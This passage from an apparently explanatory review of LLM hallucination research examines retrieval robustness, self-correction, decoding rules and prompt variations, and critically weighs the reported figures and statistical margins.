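3. After doing this for each document, the system picks one of the answers. The better of two selection rules uses a weighted sum of s and a consistency score c:

$$c = \frac{1}{\text{PPL}(a \mid q, d, s = 0)}$$

PPL is perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. Setting s to 0 marks the document as irrelevant, so c is high if the model would have given the answer a high probability anyway. An answer therefore scores highest if it comes from a relevant document and also fits what the model learned in training.

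Wang and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with short answers, using only the top document. REAR and Self-RAG, an earlier method with the same aim, performed about equally well when that document was relevant, answering 73.8% and 73.5% of the questions correctly. When it was irrelevant, REAR got 20.1% right and Self-RAG 6.2%. In a separate test, REAR's accuracy fell from 53.1% to 25.5% when its training left out the practice with irrelevant documents.

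So REAR made the model more robust where the 2024 experiment had found a weakness, but the model still failed on four out of five questions when the document was irrelevant. The test counts only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the rest were false statements or refusals. REAR also requires changing the model itself, which users of a closed model like ChatGPT can't do.

Newer work also finds that the benefit depends on the documents. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* tested six models with search tools in February 2026 on questions about BBC news reports, and found that a document that lacks the necessary facts makes a wrong answer more likely. *Search From the Start* (2026) tested small models that had learned to search during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. These models were better than ordinary ones at telling supported answers from hallucinated ones, but their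 lead shrank when the context was irrelevant or missing.

### When documents and memory conflict

A relevant document doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In one example from Walters and colleagues, a model had to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss five months earlier.

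Outdated answers were more common when models read only snippets, as all the models did in 2024. Across seven model setups, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model had opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Models may read less on some kinds of questions than on others, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that reading helps. In a more direct test, the prompt included the right Wikipedia page for 50 claims about sports. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of the outdated claims when it had to find the page itself, but none when it was given the page. The smaller Qwen3-8b improved less, from accepting 16 of 49 to accepting 8.

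To study the remaining errors, Walters and colleagues gave three models an outdated statement about a footballer's club together with the player's current Wikipedia page. They estimated which club each model favored at successive layers, the stages of computation that lead to the next token. When Qwen3-8b answered wrongly, it favored the new club at first but switched to the old one in the final layers. Because the page influenced the model but not enough to change its answer, better search results alone are unlikely to fix errors of this kind.

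## Changing how the model answers: self-reflexion, decoding and prompts

Self-reflexion, new decoding rules and better prompts mostly can't supply facts that a model never learned, as search results can, so they are most likely to help when a model has the relevant knowledge but misapplies it. As before, a difference in mean MaHR of less than about 4.4 points, or 10 points in a single domain, could be due to chance.

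### Self-reflexion

Llama 2-Chat 7B, 13B and 70B each went through this loop:

1. The model answered the question.
2. It reread its answer and stated whether it contained any errors.
3. If it reported an error, it wrote a corrected answer and returned to step 2, for up to five rounds.

In self-reflexion, the models checked their own answers without search results or a second model. Only the 70B model hallucinated less afterwards, much less in the open domain and slightly less in finance and science. The smaller models could end up with more errors than before. Li and colleagues found that these models judged correct answers to be wrong and replaced them with incorrect ones.

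A formula from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, helps to show how badly revision has to go for this to happen. If a share A of the answers is right at first, and revision repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share h of the right ones, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1 - A)\,r - A\,h$$

Only about a third of Llama 2-Chat 7B's original answers were free of false statements, so its MaHR could rise only if the model spoiled good answers at more than twice the rate at which it repaired bad ones. This could happen even if the model reversed none of its original claims, because adding one false statement in a rewrite is enough to spoil an answer.

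Li and colleagues call self-reflexion an "emergent ability", which usually means one that is missing in smaller models and appears fairly suddenly at some scale. Testing three sizes of one model family can't establish that. The team tested nothing between 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the change may be gradual. Even if larger models repair only slightly more and spoil slightly less with each step up in size, the net effect will switch from harm to benefit at some point, which would look like a threshold although no ability had appeared suddenly.

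### Later tests of self-correction

Zhang's own results don't fit a simple size threshold either. Zhang had 29 open models revise their answers without outside evidence. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (grade-school math) and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (causal reasoning). On BoolQ, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell because 89% of its original answers were right, so it spoiled 159 answers and corrected only 122.

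Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, gained 25.5 points on GSM8K. Its starting accuracy was 17.4%, which is suspiciously low for grade-school math, so part of the gain may come from fixing answers that were cut off or in the wrong format the first time.

The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, while stronger encouragement to switch answers made more correct answers wrong than it corrected. The 2024 results may therefore partly reflect how the team worded its request for reflection.

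*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models can be better at fixing their own errors. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its mistakes on math problems, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected only 16.7%. But DeepSeek answered 94% of the 500 problems correctly, so it fixed about 5 of only 30 errors, too few for a firm comparison. The paper's proposed explanation, that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, is plausible but needs a larger sample.

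Newer models have had more success on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Self-correction removed an average of 66% of the errors on SAT, a logic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. On a broad set of reasoning tasks, it also helped more when the model could check its answer against explicit criteria.

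The results look much less reassuring on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. All five models scored higher after revising, but four of them lost more than half of their originally correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but only 2.5 points of its final score came from questions it had first answered correctly. The models seem to have swapped one set of guesses for another more than they found mistakes. When few answers are right at first, even random changes can raise the score on a multiple-choice test.

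Factual questions are often more like this exam than like SAT. A model can check a logic puzzle by working through it again, but if it recalls the wrong release date for a phone, it usually has no independent way to find the right one. This may also explain why the 70B model did better in 2024. A larger model has probably learned more facts, so it may more often have the ones it needs to correct a mistake.

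Outside evidence gives a model something to check its draft against. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025) compared two systems that revise a draft, and both did better with search engines. Scores were highest when the systems could read the original news article. Search snippets were usually more relevant than full web articles, from which the systems sometimes picked irrelevant passages. Walters and colleagues, by contrast, found an advantage in reading whole pages, perhaps because finding out whether a fact has changed requires more context than correcting a single claim.

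*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system, which splits an answer into single claims and searches for evidence on each. It then estimates how likely each claim is to be true, based on which documents support or contradict it and whether they agree with each other. A model rewrites the answer using the list of doubtful claims and the evidence against the false ones. Unlike the 2024 loop, the system keeps a rewrite only if the measured share of supported claims rises.

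FactCorrector gave the most reliable improvements in a comparison that included correction from the model's own knowledge. But the size of its advantage is uncertain because the same fact-checking program guided the corrections and scored the results. The 2024 RLHF experiment used GPT-4 in a similar double role.

### Two rules for choosing the next token

Decoding rules act earlier, as the model generates its answer. Greedy search is predictable but can be repetitive, while sampling adds variety at the risk of picking a wrong word. Li and colleagues tried two compromises between them on Llama 2-Chat 7B.

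*Greedy-nucleus sampling* depends on the model's confidence, measured by the entropy e of its probabilities for the next token. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. With a threshold η, the rule is

$$w_t = \begin{cases} \text{the most probable token}, & e \le \eta \\ \text{a token drawn by top-}p\text{ sampling}, & e > \eta \end{cases}$$

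*Factual-nucleus sampling*, which the team took from earlier work, assumes that randomness does more harm later in a sentence, when there is more text for the next word to fit. It therefore shrinks p with each token t:

$$p_t = \max(\beta,\; p \cdot \lambda^{t-1})$$

λ sets how fast p declines, and β is its floor. p returns to its starting value at each new sentence. For example, with a starting p of 0.9, λ = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the first token has a p of 0.9, the fifth 0.59 and the eleventh 0.31. The twelfth would have 0.28, so the floor of 0.3 applies from there to the end of the sentence. At the floor, sampling gives the same token as greedy search whenever the top token has a probability of at least 30%.

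The table compares these rules with four standard ones. Top-k sampling draws each token from the k most probable, with k set to 20 here. Beam search develops several partial answers in parallel, here five, and returns the one with the highest overall probability. All figures are percentages, and the domain columns show MaHR.

| Decoding rule | Biomedicine | Finance | Science | Education | Open domain | Mean MaHR | Mean MiHR |
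|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 69.12 | 69.41 | 49.25 | 71.52 | 77.35 | 67.3 | 25.2 |
| Top-p sampling | 79.70 | 63.36 | 49.20 | 61.45 | 74.86 | 65.7 | 25.0 |
| Top-k sampling | 76.33 | 59.43 | 50.23 | 63.99 | 72.26 | 64.4 | 25.6 |
| Beam search | 73.13 | 59.54 | 47.00 | 63.35 | 73.84 | 63.4 | 24.5 |
| Greedy-nucleus | 69.54 | 72.63 | 47.50 | 73.26 | 83.05 | 69.2 | 26.1 |
| Factual-nucleus | 75.00 | 70.68 | 41.00 | 68.39 | 76.67 | 66.3 | 24.7 |

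Li and colleagues conclude that balancing diversity and factuality reduces hallucination, but the averages don't support this for their two decoding rules. Greedy-nucleus sampling had the highest mean MaHR of all six rules, and factual-nucleus sampling was only 1 point below greedy search. Beam search, tested elsewhere in the paper, did better than both, but even its 4-point advantage over greedy search could be due to chance.

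The paper also highlights factual-nucleus sampling for good results in science, education and the open domain. The most promising result is an 8-point drop in the hallucination rate in science, though this is still within the 10-point margin. In education and the open domain, ordinary top-p sampling had lower rates.

The paper gives two versions of the top-p result in science. The table of standard rules has a MaHR of 50.20% and a MiHR of 15.13%, while the table of new rules has 49.20% and 13.13%. Every other top-p figure for this model is identical in both tables, so the differences are probably typing errors. They matter because the paper names science as an example of a field where sampling causes more hallucinations than greedy search. The first version supports this by about 1 point on each measure, but the second shows the opposite. The claim has better support in biomedicine, where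 the difference is almost 11 points.

One reason for the small effects may be that all these rules produce text one token at a time, so an early mistake can lead to a later one. Li and colleagues showed this by changing single words in ChatGPT's answers and letting it continue. ChatGPT had correctly written that Roman numerals put a smaller value before a larger one to show subtraction. When the team changed "smaller" to "larger", ChatGPT continued with "before a smaller one", which made the sentence false, although "after" would have kept it true. Beam search can drop a bad beginning if another leads to more probable text, but that text may still be false.

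### Contrastive decoding

Later work on decoding has largely moved from the amount of randomness to the scores themselves. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews methods that compare two predictions for the next token w, a preferred one p₊ and a reference p₋:

$$s(w) = a \log p_+(w) - b \log p_-(w)$$

DoLa, one of the best-known methods, compares the model's final layer with an earlier one. Suppose the model is naming the capital of Australia, and the final layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 45% and "Canberra" 40%, while an earlier layer gave them 40% and 10%. Greedy search would pick Sydney. With a = b = 1, Canberra scores log(40/10) = 1.39 and Sydney log(45/40) = 0.12, so DoLa would pick Canberra. A word that rises from 0.0001% to 0.1% would score higher still, so contrastive decoders usually consider only words that the preferred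 prediction already makes plausible.

The method assumes that probability gained in later layers is a sign of truth. Huang points out that a wrong answer can just as well gain probability this way. Context-aware decoding has a similar weakness. It compares predictions with and without a supplied document, so it may raise the probability of a wrong date if the document contains one.

Huang also describes a decoder that mixes in scores from a prompt telling the model to abstain. It gives abstaining more weight when the model has low confidence in both its memory and the document. This may be more promising than another way of ranking guesses, given how much answering "I don't know" reduced wrong answers in the training experiments by Wei and colleagues.

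*No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough benchmark for DoLa, citing a score of 32.2% for Llama 2-Chat 7B on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. TruthX, which edits the model's internal representations, reached 54.2%, and GPT-4o scored 81.4% without either method. For anyone free to choose a model, that choice probably matters more than the decoder. Contrastive decoding also requires access to token probabilities or internal layers, which companies often don't provide. Li and colleagues faced a similar limit with ChatGPT, whose interface allowed only greedy search and top-p sampling.

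### Prompts

Anyone can change a prompt, even for a closed model. Li and colleagues tested eleven variations of a basic prompt on ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat 7B. The table shows means across five domains, in percent.

| Prompt | ChatGPT, MaHR | ChatGPT, MiHR | Llama 2-Chat 7B, MaHR | Llama 2-Chat 7B, MiHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 46.6 | 13.8 | 67.3 | 25.2 |
| Task description rewritten by hand | 45.5 | 13.7 | 68.1 | 25.6 |
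| Task description written by ChatGPT | 45.6 | 13.5 | 66.6 | 25.7 |
| Question rewritten by ChatGPT | 47.5 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 26.8 |
| Task description after the question | 49.7 | 14.9 | 66.5 | 26.0 |
| Example answers chosen by hand | 42.0 | 15.0 | 63.8 | 24.7 |
| Example answers to similar questions | 42.1 | 14.4 | 63.7 | 26.4 |
| Example answers written by ChatGPT | 35.1 | 16.6 | 55.9 | 24.8 |
| Information about the domain | 47.0 | 14.0 | 70.5 | 27.2 |
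| A role, such as scientist | 47.7 | 14.0 | 70.5 | 26.9 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 44.5 | 13.1 | 71.1 | 27.1 |
| CoT with worked examples | 44.0 | 15.4 | 67.1 | 26.4 |

Only the examples written by ChatGPT changed MaHR by more than the 4.4-point margin in both models, cutting it by more than 11 points in each. The other two kinds of example lowered ChatGPT's MaHR by about 4.5 points, just over the margin, and Llama's by less than 4. But the ChatGPT-written examples raised ChatGPT's MiHR and barely changed Llama's. As with retrieval, shorter answers could explain this, since models tend to copy the length and style of the examples they receive. In the open domain, ChatGPT's MaHR fell from 59.8% to 29.2% while its MiHR stayed at about 18%. The average share of false statements in its flawed answers therefore rose from 30% to 62%, as one would expect if many answers had shrunk to a sentence or two.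 This makes the lower MaHR weak evidence of better accuracy.

Li and colleagues also recommend more detailed task descriptions, especially in biomedicine and science. Descriptions rewritten by hand lowered MaHR in both fields for both models, but by less than 7 points each time. Those written by ChatGPT raised MaHR in biomedicine for both models.

Prompts that included a role or domain information didn't help on average. Both helped ChatGPT in finance and hurt it in science, and did the opposite for Llama 2-Chat 7B. These changes were all under 5 points, so the prompts probably had little effect in either field, although the paper describes their effect as mixed and says they can make answers more accurate in finance and science.

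### Chain-of-thought

Zero-shot CoT adds only the phrase "Let's think step-by-step" to the prompt. It lowered ChatGPT's mean MaHR by 2.1 points and raised Llama's by 3.8. Li and colleagues conclude that CoT significantly helps larger models and makes hallucination worse in smaller ones. But both changes could be due to chance, and the two models differ in far more than size, so the results are weak evidence that the effect of CoT depends on size.

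The version with worked examples fits the claim less well. It left Llama's mean MaHR almost unchanged. ChatGPT's mean MaHR fell by 2.6 points, but its MiHR rose, mainly because the rate in education went from 17.2% to 25.2%.

Written-out reasoning can also affect the measurement, because it gives GPT-4 more statements to check. Llama's MiHR and MaHR both rose under zero-shot CoT, so longer answers alone probably don't explain its worse result. Later studies of models trained to reason also disagree about how reasoning affects hallucination.

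### Rewriting the question

When ChatGPT rewrote the questions, mean MaHR rose by about 1 point in both models. Li and colleagues had some reason to expect better questions to help, because ChatGPT hallucinated less on questions that people rated higher for readability, formality and concreteness. But that is only a correlation. A question about an obscure protein may be hard both to read and to answer, and clearer wording won't change how much the model knows about the protein.

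Cho and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-4o on 16 sets of questions. Its average accuracy was 68.1% on the original questions. Applying the same type of rewrite to every question gave between 61.9% and 68.2%, depending on the type, and adding detail gave the lowest accuracy.

They then used a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that learns by trial and error which option works best in which situation. It used 17 features of a question, such as whether it required specialist knowledge, to choose one of five kinds of rewrite. In one example, a rewrite spelled out the limits of an ambiguous counting question, and GPT-4o's answer changed from 8 to the correct 9. Average accuracy with the best bandit was 76.6%.

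This gain is hard to trust. A simpler bandit that ignored the question's features scored 75.6%, more than 7 points above the best single rewrite. If questions arrive in random order, such a bandit can't be expected to beat that rewrite, because its expected accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of the rewrites it chooses from. The bandits and the fixed rewrites were therefore probably tested under different conditions. The comparison among bandits is more informative. The best one scored 4.4 points higher than the same algorithm without the features, but only 1 point higher than the strongest bandit that ignored them.

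The bandit also learned from rewards based on known correct answers, which a chatbot's users can't supply. Zhang tried a similar idea for self-correction, training a program to predict from the first answer whether revising it would help. For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that the training and test questions were separate. In some other cases, selective revision didn't help. On Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder 30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising selectively left it at 56.1%.
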